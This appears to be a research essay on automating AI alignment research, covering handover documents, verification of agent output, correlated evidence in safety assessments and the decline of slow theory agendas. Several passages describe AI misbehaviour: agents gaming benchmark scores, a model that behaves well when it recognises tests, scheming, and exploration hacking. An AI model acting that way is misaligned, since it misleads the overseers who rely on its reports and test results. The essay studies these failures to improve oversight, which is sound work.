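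The results of the two experiments on automated alignment research seem to conflict on whether human direction helps. In the spring experiment, agents did better when each was given its own vague suggestion to start from. In the August experiment, agents that started from a safety researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on problems of this kind.

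They also note that the comparison doesn't test whether human ideas help, since every run began with the same survey of human research. Leaving out that survey made the agents' results worse, as did removing the forum where agents read each other's results. Without the forum, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23 to 17 percent in a single run on sycophancy. Losing internet access made no detectable difference. One run per condition is weak evidence, but it suggests that agents gain more from a well-organised record of past work than from being told which idea to try first.

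Neither experiment tested long-horizon theory. In both, people had already chosen the problem and how to score it, and only the human guidance on how to raise the score varied. Nesov's argument, however, is about choosing the problem. The agents also never had to settle a definition or work for months without knowing whether they were making progress. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

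Giving agents bad human ideas did no measurable harm in the August runs. But those agents were free to drop the ideas, and they could see from the leaderboard when something else was scoring higher. An AI continuing a theorist's agenda would have to work out by argument whether another approach was better.

More relevant evidence comes from *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026), which compares research ideas that AI systems drew from the literature with the choices human researchers had made. The best AI idea for each paper matched 42 percent of the checklist items about the research problem, but only 16 percent of those about the gap in earlier work and 12 percent of those about the motivation and the method. This measure counts every departure from the human paper as a failure, even if it was an improvement. Still, the results suggest that an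 AI system that knows only the published literature will fairly often choose the same topic as human researchers but approach it differently.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) likewise found that people were still pivotal in directing agents that create benchmarks, most of all in coming up with ideas. Creating a benchmark is partly like developing a theory of goals, because somebody has to decide what is worth measuring.

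### What to write down

The institute's theorists can prepare for a handover by writing a package, a set of documents that would let an AI system continue their work without asking them anything. Lack of context already limits what agents can do. According to Africa, Anthropic named insufficient context and tools as the remaining obstacles to automating its staff's work, and responded partly with shared documents.

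The package should begin with the problem and the reason for it, because agents are poor at working out the motivation themselves. If the problem is to find a definition of a goal, for example, the theorists should add that an engineer must be able to use the definition to find out what a trained system is pursuing, which rules out definitions under which a parked car has a goal.

The definitions come next, including the rejected ones. Each candidate definition needs a list of cases it has to get right, such as a thermostat, a chess program, a company and a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. The theorists should write statements in Lean where they can, as one reader did for natural latents long before anyone had a valid proof.

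Mathematics has a good precedent for this kind of work. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects Paul Erdős's problems. Erdős sometimes stated them ambiguously, so Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems on the site went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Some had been solved years before without anyone updating their status. A careful list can evidently help people find existing answers.

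The package also needs a test of success. Africa's example is a definition of deceptive alignment (when a model behaves well only to avoid correction) precise enough that someone could write an evaluation and be confident it measures the right thing. The theory of goals has no such evaluation yet, so its theorists would have to use weaker tests. They could require a definition to handle all the listed cases, imply a few specific theorems, and make at least one falsifiable prediction about a real model. One reader of Nesov's post thought that if AI help is near, a way to verify an approach is among the most important things to prepare.

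Researchers leave out dead ends more often than any other part. Wen and colleagues point out that scientists usually publish what worked and skip the promising ideas that failed, whereas agents record every failure by default. They also found that their agents made the best use of each other's findings when they could browse all of them as local files. When the agents had to query a database, they searched by keyword and missed things they hadn't known to look for. For each dead end, the theorists should say why the idea failed. "We couldn't make it work" and "here is a counterexample" call for very different responses, and agents working on open questions have tended to drop ideas after one bad test.

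The spring experiment suggests that the package should define the question precisely but leave the method open. Agents that had to follow a fixed workflow rushed into full experiments, while those without one first ran small tests of an idea's main assumption. The theorists could describe several directions, say how confident they are in each, and state what would make them abandon it. This would also partly address the worry about entrenching bad ideas.

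The institute can test the package now. Chen and colleagues' agents started every attempt in a fresh session, with only written notes on what they had tried, so continuing from documents is already routine for agents. The theorists could give their draft to a current model, ask it which three problems it would work on next and why, and compare its answer with their own. If it picks the wrong problems, they will learn what they forgot to write down. The exercise costs a few dollars and is worth repeating with each new model.

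An open package should leave out some material, such as the weaknesses of the institute's monitor, because developers may train future models on anything public. A commenter on Nesov's post gave research on hiding information from AI as an example of work that is useful to people but unsuitable to hand over to AI. Manheim replied that people could still investigate such questions with AI's help, though the bar would be higher.

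### Pipelines, open research and parallel work

AI can automate a pipeline or the research itself. In a pipeline, people design a process and AI carries it out repeatedly. For the institute's monitor, one model could invent situations in which an agent hides its intentions, a second could play the agent, and the monitor would try to catch it. A simple check, such as whether a certain file has changed, would show whether the monitor should have flagged the agent. If the research itself were automated, AI would also decide what to monitor and how.

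Current models are good enough for many research pipelines, and a well-built pipeline improves as soon as its owner swaps in a better model. Theorists can use one to test definitions. Whenever somebody proposes a definition, agents could test it on all the standard cases, search for counterexamples, translate it into Lean and try to prove the required theorems. People would still propose the definitions, at least for now.

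Pipelines need little writing beyond the code, but research that agents will conduct themselves needs proposals. Once agents can carry out projects with little human effort, some researchers may do more good by writing twenty proposals than by carrying out one. Writing many proposals works best when the projects don't depend on each other. Suppose the theory needs 120 agent-months of proofs, and the longest chain in which each proof relies on the one before takes 6 months. Ten agents need at least a year. Twenty might finish in 6 months, but a hundred can't go any faster, because most of them will be waiting for another agent's result.

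A package should therefore state which results depend on which. The theorists can then look for ways to shorten the longest chain of dependent results, such as letting agents assume an unproved result and build on it. Lean makes this easy, since a user can leave a gap in a proof and the software keeps track of it. If assuming a result cut the chain from 6 months to 2, up to 60 agents could be useful. The assumed result may turn out to be false, so agents should try to refute it before anyone builds much on it.

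The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute organised its agenda for parallel work before agents could do much of it. The team starts from a safety case, an argument that a system is safe, and looks for gaps. It expected that it could state many of these gaps as well-defined problems in established fields such as theoretical computer science, then fund experts who had never worked on alignment to solve them. Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, gives debate between AI systems as one example. Another is preventing exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain behaviour during training so that training can't reinforce it. Researchers can judge solutions by proof or by experiment. If a complexity theorist can solve a problem without learning about alignment, an agent can probably take it up too, and the safety case records why the answer matters.

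Earlier-stage agendas are harder to divide into separate proposals. When the result of each step determines the next question, a list of twenty proposals is mostly guesswork after the second.

### ARC's agenda as a package

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, has turned part of a very ambitious agenda into something close to a package. *Returning to ARC* describes the aim as finding mechanistic explanations for what neural networks do and using them to detect and address misalignment. Such an explanation should let someone predict a network's behaviour from its weights, the numbers learned in training, without running it.

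In 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd turned the simplest case into a competition. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open* describes the task, which is to predict the average output of every hidden neuron in a network with random weights when the inputs are drawn randomly from a standard normal distribution. Each neuron outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise.

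The obvious method is to run the network on many inputs and take averages. If a neuron's output has variance *V*, then *n* samples leave an expected squared error of *V*/*n*, so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times the samples. For neurons in the first layer there is a much better way. A neuron's total input is itself normally distributed, and its average output is exactly

‖*w*‖ / √(2π)

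where ‖*w*‖ is the length of its list of weights, the square root of the sum of their squares. If that length is 1, the average is about 0.40, and nobody has to run anything. In later layers the inputs are no longer normal, so this formula is only an approximation and its errors can build up. Contestants have to find something that beats sampling on the same computing budget, and they may use language models to help.

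Written as a package, the agenda looks roughly like this.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Problem and reason | Predict what a network does from its weights, so that people can detect misalignment they would not see in tests |
| Definitions | Random network, normally distributed inputs, average output of each neuron |
| Test of success | Smaller error than sampling on the same computing budget |
| Dead ends | Methods that failed, with the measurements that ruled them out |
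| Order of dependence | Random networks, then trained networks, then detecting misalignment |

Contestants are helping to fill in the row for dead ends. One published 69 research directions that had led nowhere, with the measurements that ruled out each one, which is a more thorough record than most human theorists have left.

The test's main weakness is that it covers only the first step in the last row. AIcrowd calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard". An agent given only the score might exploit some feature of random weights that disappears with training, and so score well without helping the agenda. ARC's prizes partly guard against this. The first phase's $50,000 rewards algorithmic contributions as well as scores, according to jamesrahenry's plain-language explanation of the contest, and the judges read technical write-ups to assess those contributions.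 A package for agents could also include a hidden test on small trained networks, much as Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark for each failure.

Even then, nobody would have measured whether methods for predicting averages can be used to detect misalignment. The theorists would have to give the AI their argument for that step and mark the parts that are doubtful.

### Agendas that expect AI's help

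Resolution is the largest attempt so far to organise theoretical research around AI labour. It aims to pursue several theoretical agendas together, partly because progress in one can fill gaps in another. For example, learning theory might show whether training can reach the safe outcomes that debate is meant to produce. Resolution plans to check AI's work with both proofs and experiments, since a result that passes one may fail the other.

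Resolution thinks its automation will at first look more like ordinary programming with agents, in which people and AI take turns building something large, than like leaving agents to work alone on a list of fully specified problems. Much of the preparation is mundane, such as writing instructions for coding agents and building tools that let one model check its work against a model from another family. Taking turns is probably more realistic than a single handover for a theory that is still changing. The package would then be a working document that theorists and agents both revise, and it would already be in use when better AI arrived.

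Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* names five researchers, who are working on how minds form concepts, on trust and legitimacy, and on better foundations for game theory. They joined partly to try using AI to speed up their work, though Gillen isn't sure how much it will help. Gillen also thinks that this work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and gives higher priority to delaying or stopping the race towards it. Gillen does the research that Nesov was defending, but is much more pessimistic than Nesov.

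The announcement lists topics and background reading but no tests of success, which is normal for a field at this stage. Gillen wants the team to stay curious, because without curiosity researchers easily drift away from the deep confusions they need to resolve. This limits what any package can convey. Theorists can write down a definition and the cases it fails on, but they may find it hard to explain why an apparently adequate definition still bothers them. They should try anyway, because an agent given only the formal statement would lack the complaint "this works, but it seems to miss the point."

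*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what the AI's owner could do if the US government took over the development of advanced AI. It recommends that the project develop comprehensive agendas for using automated research to improve safety, and give each safety agenda it pursues a separate team, because nobody knows which will succeed. The teams would meet regularly and could merge if one direction looked especially promising. A company could adopt a smaller version today by making one employee responsible for each outside agenda it might want to continue. That person would keep the agenda's package up to date, try it on every new model, and ask for agents once models were ready to use it.

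## Checking the research that AI produces

Once hundreds of agents are working on an agenda, they will produce more papers, proofs and experiments than people can read. In the August experiment on ten alignment failures, Chen and colleagues got roughly 150 scored methods for each failure, for at most about $960 in model use. If a researcher needed two hours to check each method and earned $150 an hour, as the study's human participants did, checking all the methods for one failure would take 300 hours and cost $45,000. Chen and colleagues avoided most of that work by using benchmark scores to pick out the few methods that deserved a close look, which researchers can't do when their questions have no score.

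*Managing Verification Debt* (2026) describes the likely effects as unchecked results pile up: good ideas go unnoticed, errors spread into later work, and researchers come to depend on output they have no time to verify. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) estimates that the gap between what agents produce and what people can check could grow by a factor of 250 to 30,000 within five years. That range assumes that the amount of research grows as fast as the length of task an agent can finish, and that people get no better at checking. Both assumptions are doubtful, but the gap will very probably grow.

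For example, a team of ten might divide its time between directing agents and checking their results. Someone who directs agents full-time gets 20 results a month from them, someone who checks full-time gets through five, and the team uses only checked results. The team does best with two people directing and eight checking, which gives it 40 usable results a month. With the best split in each case, doubling the agents' output would raise the total to 44, while doubling the speed of checking would raise it to 67. This team should therefore care much more about faster checking than about faster agents.

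The example assumes that people who take enough time always reach the right verdict. In alignment research, they may not.

### Mistakes that reviewers miss

The plan to automate alignment research depends on checking being easier than discovery. Leike told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that this is true of many tasks, including alignment research. Checking was easier in the spring experiment, but that experiment had an objective score. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that alignment research also involves many judgements that people get systematically wrong. Agents could therefore convince a company that a dangerous system is safe, even without meaning to deceive anyone.

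In the paper, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute call a task crisp if experts reliably agree on what counts as success, as they do for a proof, and fuzzy if it has no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. People can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, for example, even if they can't write down a rule for recognising one. Others are hard to supervise because human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, despite a lack of evidence, that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment and Einstein's special relativity.

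Two such tasks come up whenever a company decides whether to deploy a new model. Somebody has to make what Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the model is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal). This assessment might be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's opinion. Nobody can safely test a powerful AI system by giving it the chance to cause a disaster, so the assessors must use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. They have to judge how much these substitutes reveal about the new model, and then combine all the results into one probability.

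Work that looks crisp also involves fuzzy judgements. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviour to look for, which situations to set up, how to interpret the model's response and what to report. The institute's director therefore can't simply give the fuzzy tasks to people and trust agents with the rest.

People make errors of judgement too, but there is reason to expect an AI system's errors to be harder to catch. Developers train agents partly on human approval, which removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose reviewers catch 80 percent of obvious errors and 10 percent of subtle ones. A human draft with ten errors, eight obvious and two subtle, would have 3.4 left after review, on average. An agent's draft with only six errors, two obvious and four subtle, would have 4.0 left.

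Agents also make mistakes that a human colleague probably wouldn't. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. In the spring experiment, Wen and colleagues did not predict how their agents would cheat. Some agents worked out correct answers by changing one prediction and watching whether the score rose. Another noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it had the student model choose that answer and ignore the teacher. Some tricks even worked on the separate test questions that researchers use to expose shortcuts. Wen and colleagues disqualified the cheating they found, so the experiment is good evidence that agents make unexpected mistakes, but not that people can't catch them.

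Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of today's errors are relatively easy to catch. They expect this to change as agents take on harder work, produce it faster than people can read it carefully, and use arguments that people can't follow. Agents may also start inventing the measures that other agents optimize, and a flaw in one measure would then affect every study that relied on it.

In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose mistakes. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the same institute's alignment team, explains why this may not work for alignment. Developers who want AI to make money can test it on a simulated investment account, then on a real one. If it fails, they lose some money and learn from the failure. The equivalent direct test of alignment is to deploy a superintelligence and see whether it causes a catastrophe.

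Safer tests are more informative if AI improves gradually, because each new model will resemble the last. A reader of the note was reassured that progress has so far been rapid but continuous. But gradual progress helps less if every safety assessment relies on the same mistaken assumption and no model has yet been capable enough to expose it.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

An overall safety assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Suppose a company starts with a 20 percent chance that its new model is scheming, and agents then write ten papers that each halve the odds. The initial odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. If the papers are independent, the final odds are

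0.25 × (1/2)^10 ≈ 0.00024

which is a probability of about 0.02 percent.

Now suppose that each paper reports a test, and that all ten tests rely on the same theory of how training shapes a model's behaviour. The theory has a 10 percent chance of being false. If it is true, a model that isn't scheming always passes, while a scheming model passes each test half the time. If it is false, every model passes, so the tests are worthless. In 10,000 such cases, 2,000 models would be scheming, and the results would be as follows:

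- All 8,000 models that aren't scheming pass all ten tests.
- The theory is true for 1,800 of the scheming models, and about two of these pass all ten by luck.
- The theory is false for the other 200 scheming models, and all of them pass.

So about 202 of the 8,202 models that pass, or 2.5 percent, are scheming. That is about a hundred times the risk the company would calculate if it treated the papers as independent, even though every paper reported its results correctly. The same method gives the remaining risk for other sets of evidence.

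| Evidence | Remaining chance of scheming |
|---|---|
| Ten independent papers | 0.02% |
| Ten papers that share one doubtful theory | 2.5% |
| A hundred papers that share it | 2.4% |
| Ten papers that share it, after other work halves the chance that it is false | 1.3% |
| Two sets of five papers, each relying on a separate theory with a 10% chance of being false | 0.4% |

Adding ninety more papers of the same kind barely reduces the risk. A single study that makes the theory more certain nearly halves it, and splitting the original ten papers between two unrelated theories cuts it to a sixth. A lab with plenty of agents should therefore use some of them to test shared assumptions or to try approaches that don't rely on them.

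Banks made a similar mistake before the 2008 financial crisis. They valued bundles of mortgages using data from years when house prices had only risen. When prices fell, loans that had seemed largely independent defaulted at the same time.

In practice, assessors don't have a list of shared assumptions or know how likely each is to be false. Agents that run on the same model are likely to share its blind spots, and human reviewers share biases too. A shared assumption can also suddenly become false. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at once.

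One reader of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues thought it overstated the risk of overconfidence. The reader argued that people will know some AI research is bad, even if they can't tell which, so they will discount all of it. Millions of AI papers might then shift people's views only as much as thousands of human ones would. If so, most of the agents' work would be wasted, but people would not be badly misled.

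People may well react this way, but discounting each paper doesn't correct for an assumption the papers share. If a cautious assessor let each paper reduce the odds by only a tenth, the estimate would still fall below 0.05 percent after 60 papers, while the real risk in the example would be about 2.4 percent.

### Training agents for work people can't judge

Developers can't fix these errors simply by training agents on more human feedback, because the feedback has the same flaws. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two alternatives.

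One way to prepare AI agents for research that people can't reliably judge is to train them on related tasks that people can judge, and rely on the skill to generalize. For example, developers who want an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it learns what makes models behave honestly. But if those tests don't measure honesty well, the agent may learn only to predict the results of bad tests. To find out, the developers would have to judge the experiments it designs, which they couldn't do reliably in the first place.

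Bowkis and colleagues argue that models' skill at writing, a fuzzy task, need not mean that skills carry over between tasks, because people can judge writing well enough for developers to train models on it directly. To rely on generalization for harder tasks, developers would need either a way to judge the results or a theory that predicts when a skill will carry over, which researchers still lack.

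The other alternative is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. For example, two AI systems could debate whether a paper is flawed until they narrow their disagreement to one step, which a person then judges. This helps if the step is easier to judge than the whole paper. But the person may still have to decide how well results from a small, deliberately misaligned model apply to a large one, and experts may disagree about that. Existing methods also lack a good way to combine answers that are probabilities that depend on one another, as in the example of the ten papers.

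Carlsmith has similar doubts about how far scalable oversight can go. He thinks a huge team of average online workers would struggle to evaluate new research in string theory, even if they divided it into small tasks and listened to AI systems debate it. But he points out that automating alignment research only requires people to evaluate work at the level of top human experts, which should be much easier than evaluating superhuman work.

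He also points out that people rarely judge a piece of work entirely on its own merits. A detective may believe Bob's detailed, consistent alibi partly because Bob seems unlikely to have invented it. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. A code reviewer may catch a colleague's honest mistakes but miss bugs the colleague has deliberately hidden. Reviewers usually have good reason to think a colleague isn't hiding bugs, but much less reason to think the same of an AI system. Better evidence about how AI agents behave would therefore make every review more trustworthy.

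### Using experiments to improve the checking

Carlsmith's hopes for automation rest largely on using agents' experiments to find better ways of checking other research. His essay suggests several experiments:

- Keep recent string theory results out of an AI system's training data. Then see whether physicists from other fields can use the system to reproduce them.
- Put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether AI debate helps those people find them.
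- Train a model on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones that people can still mark. The results give some idea of how it will do on problems they can't mark.

In all three, the researchers know the right answer and the people or models they are testing do not. Agents could therefore run many versions and keep the methods that work best.

Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision for the spring experiment partly for this reason. If agents found a method that worked across many fields, developers could use it to train agents to evaluate fuzzier work, such as planning a research project. The one method tried at production scale brought no measurable gain, but Leike, who took part in the study, is still optimistic. He writes in his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved* that the problem "increasingly looks solvable".

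Wen and colleagues expect the hardest part of alignment research to be designing evaluations that agents can optimize without exploiting flaws in them. They also expect that agents trained only for high scores will eventually produce ideas people can't easily verify, and suggest training agents to make their work understandable. That would help reviewers, but if people rated explanations for clarity, agents might learn to write ones that only seem clear. Developers could instead test whether an explanation lets readers predict what the method will do in a new experiment.

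Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues about much of the research that is needed. Both suggest testing whether non-experts can use AI to judge expert work, and Bowkis and colleagues also want to test agents on sets of related events whose outcomes are known. An agent that treats related events as independent will make overconfident forecasts, so researchers can score it on a version of the ten-paper problem. But these tests can only use connections that somebody has already discovered, and a new kind of model might fail in a way that links studies nobody thought were related.

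Carlsmith differs from Bowkis and colleagues mainly in how much he expects from experiments on checking AI research. He is cautiously optimistic that people can, without major conceptual advances, build an AI system that does alignment research as well as top experts, though he accepts that judging whether it is safe will be partly a conceptual task. Bowkis and colleagues think undetected errors in that judgement could be catastrophic. The experiments are worth doing on either view, but a company setting a date for handing research over to AI shouldn't assume they will succeed.

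Companies also need better ways to evaluate AI's work in medicine, engineering and business, so they will pay for some of this research anyway. Carlsmith finds that somewhat reassuring, but he warns that the results might come too late. If companies automate capability research first, they may not turn to other sciences until little time is left for alignment work.

### Budgeting for review

The director has to decide how thoroughly staff should check each kind of result. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) models a journal editor who similarly has to decide how closely reviewers should examine each paper when their time is limited. In the model, the time reviewers offer depends on how much reviewing contributes to science compared with their other options. Agents may make those options more attractive, because a researcher can use a spare afternoon to start several experiments. The institute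 should therefore pay for review and budget for it in every project, as it would for computing power.

Staff can let Lean check the theory's proofs and spend their review time on the definitions and formal statements. For the monitor, they can check a random sample of the test cases that agents write. If they check 30 and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one in ten of all the cases has a fault they would notice. Results that determine whether people trust a new model need much closer attention, and someone outside the original team should repeat them.

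AI can do some of the routine checking. In the August experiment, an AI monitor compared each method's short paper with its code, and rejected the method if the two differed or if the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the work. But AI reviewers are less dependable at judging whether a study is good. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that automated reviews can be coherent and still miss decisive flaws, and that code can run without errors but implement the wrong algorithm. The director should therefore limit the number of agents on fuzzy work to what human reviewers can keep up with.

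Research on oversight has to start well before companies depend on it, and OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher is only 15 months away. Agents can speed up much of the work, but testing whether non-experts can judge expert research requires human participants, and more computing power won't shorten the time they need to read it.

These experiments also need finished research that no model has seen. Published results may end up in training data, so the director could keep a few completed projects private for now, along with their code, notes and records of meetings. In a year or two, staff could give an agent the first half of a project and compare what it does next with what the researchers did.

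## How long-horizon agendas come to be neglected, and what protects them

Suppose the institute assigns 15 of its 30 researchers to the theory of goals and 15 to the monitor, and the director intends to keep that split. A few years later, only three or four people still work on the theory, and nobody remembers deciding to shrink it. Slow agendas often lose staff this way, through a series of decisions that each seemed sensible. But some agendas shrink because they weren't working, so the director also has to know when to end one.

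### Visible results

Managers tend to give people and computing power to teams that have something to show for them. Say that at each budget round the director divides the staff in proportion to what each programme has produced since the last one. If a person on the monitor produces 1.5 times as many visible results as a person on the theory, then after *n* rounds the theory's share of the staff is

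1 / (1 + 1.5^*n*)

The theory's share of the staff falls from 50 percent to 40 percent after one budget round and to under 12 percent, or between three and four people, after five. Five rounds take five years with annual budgets and 15 months with quarterly ones. Agents speed up the decline because they help most where a computer can score the results. If they raised the monitor team's advantage to 4.5 times, the theory would have less than 5 percent of the staff after two rounds.

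Credit for research can have the same effect. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) describes the problem in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network's internal workings produce its answers. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation, so researchers use weaker tests. Nobody wants to write a paper that uses a slightly stricter test, because it takes more work and the result looks no more impressive than the last.

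Gao, who works at OpenAI, was defending the field's most ambitious aim, a full understanding of how neural networks work. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had just given up that aim. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team now starts from a problem that matters for making advanced AI safe and measures its progress with a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models. The team tries to find out within two weeks whether a research direction is working, and drops it if there is no sign that it is.

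The team had learned this from experience. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that people can hopefully interpret. The researchers mostly measured how accurately the parts reproduced the original activity, which was a poor guide to whether the parts were useful. They learned more from practical tests, where classifiers built from the parts mostly did no better on unfamiliar data than ordinary classifiers, but the method was good at finding things nobody had been looking for, such as a model's hidden goal.

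Despite years of work on sparse autoencoders, a much simpler method did better when applied to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's alignment tests had found no misbehaviour in the model because it had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted the pattern associated with being tested from the model's internal activity, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 percent.

DeepMind's team moved towards measurable work partly because measurement had exposed a real weakness in its earlier research. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that if everyone follows, the methods that survive will be those that beat a simple baseline, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. Gao adds that AGI will probably look very different from current models, so researchers need knowledge that will outlast those models.

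Gao can also point to progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour using more than two dozen of a model's components, which had 64 channels each and over 1,500 in total. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, its models are specially trained to be easy to interpret, which somewhat biases the comparison in the new method's favour.

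Researchers are drawn by enjoyment as well as by visible results. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, says the field grew from a handful of people to hundreds in five years, while its most ambitious aim was still far off. Nanda and colleagues concede that some of the field should keep following its curiosity, but they expect too many researchers to do so because they enjoy it.

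### OpenAI's 20 percent

Product deadlines and pressure from rivals can crowd out slow work even after a company has promised to protect it. OpenAI's Superalignment team never got close to the 20 percent of computing power the company promised in July 2023, according to about six people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). The team drew on the company's ordinary budget, which managers revised every quarter, and managers routinely turned down its requests for more between budgets. The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

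One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent, and the possible readings give very different amounts. If OpenAI's total computing power doubled every year and the team could use 20 percent of the July 2023 amount in each of the four years, its share of the total would fall to 2.5 percent by the fourth. If the 20 percent had to last all four years, the share would start at 5 percent and end at about 0.6 percent. The source mentioned another reading, in which the team got 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth, so nobody could prove before July 2027 that OpenAI had broken its promise.

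Most of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, though one said it had been there from the start. That month Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, but Altman came back. The team had depended on Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to win arguments about computing power. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then disbanded the team and found other work for the remaining 25 or so people. Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that spring, told Fortune (2024) that the company's staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

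These accounts come mostly from people who sympathised with the team. That summer, OpenAI told US senators that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company. Its announcement did say many teams would contribute, but OpenAI also called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet", which makes the refusals hard to explain. A year later, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) found no named successor to the team.

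The research continued because people took it elsewhere. In December 2023 the team had published experiments on weak-to-strong supervision, and in spring 2026 nine of Anthropic's agents worked on the same problem. Leike, who was by then at Anthropic, took part in the 2026 work, as did Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had also left OpenAI.

### Researchers who expect too little time

Other groups might not take up the theory of goals so easily. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, made agent foundations its focus in 2013. In 2017 it turned to a more engineering-heavy programme, but by the end of 2020 one of its leaders thought this had "largely failed", according to a later strategy update (MIRI, 2024). In 2023 it put policy and public communication first, hoping for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It had lost hope that anyone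 would find a technical solution in time, and politicians and the public had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. MIRI polled its researchers that autumn, and their median forecast was that AGI was nine years away.

Lack of money doesn't explain the change. MIRI had spent $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year since 2019, and MIRI (2024) expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. Its leaders considered keeping the agent foundations team as an independent group under MIRI's sponsorship, but MIRI (2024) announced in its June newsletter that MIRI and the team would part. A MIRI staff member said that the leaders had too little hope in the work to keep supporting it, but was glad that the work existed.

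A field that loses people this way makes slower progress, which gives those who remain more reason to leave. It also loses the research time that people spend looking for money. Abram Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote that much of the research time in the first half of that year went to deciding the team's future, and later to applying for grants and jobs. A new group, AFFINE, sought funding for several former MIRI staff but got only small amounts.

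One reader of the newsletter had drafted an open letter against the decision, arguing that the research should be ready for a time when AI could help with it. After talking to the team, the reader came to think the research would be better off in its own institution than in one that had lost faith in it. AI help arrived about two years later, with the proof about natural latents. MIRI may still have been right that too little time remained, but it had reasoned from the pace of human researchers, and that part of its reasoning is now out of date.

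By June 2026 the change was complete, at least in the new papers MIRI listed in its newsletter *Announcing* (2026). All six came from its technical governance team.

### A reason that never runs out

"Better AI will do it" is often a sound reason to postpone research, as the example of five researchers and two projects showed. But people can repeat it every year for as long as AI keeps improving. In 2023 OpenAI hoped that an automated alignment researcher would help it solve alignment by mid-2027, but its target for an automated researcher of any kind is now March 2028. A theorist who stopped work in 2023 to wait for that help would still be waiting, and the new target would give them a reason to wait longer.

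Postponing research also makes it harder to resume. Toby Ord points out in Wiblin (2026) that a researcher who hands a four-hour task to AI misses the understanding they would have gained by doing it. If the institute's theorists stop looking for definitions for three years, they will probably be worse at judging the definitions AI then proposes, and some will have left.

### Who works on what

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) has the most detailed public count of people by agenda. It estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025. Adding up its list of active organisations by category gives these figures:

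| Category | Full-time staff | Share of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of language models | 82 | 14% |
| AI control | 11 | 2% |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 1% |
| Other theory | 4 | Under 1% |

MIRI had accounted for another ten people in agent foundations, more than half of the total, until it closed its programme.

The numbers are rough guesses from team pages and published work. Each organisation has one category, so all 40 people counted at Anthropic appear under interpretability. Several readers thought the figures for large companies were too low, and one suspected that the total should be 50 to 100 percent higher. Arb Research, which counts differently, estimates that more than 500 people work "in some sense" on adjusting models by optimising their output, which is the everyday alignment work of AI companies. Shallow Review of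 Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 people work on the approach DeepMind's team has adopted. Despite these differences, the overall conclusion is still that very few people work on agent foundations.

A small field isn't necessarily neglected. If two fields matter equally and returns are logarithmic, as in the rule for dividing the institute's staff, one more person adds about 15 times as much to a field of 8 as to a field of 122. So the present split is right for someone who thinks interpretability is about 15 times as valuable as theory. Charbel-Raphaël's guess that short timelines make long-horizon research ten times less useful would account for a factor of ten of that difference. Someone who thinks interpretability is only three times as valuable should want many more theorists.

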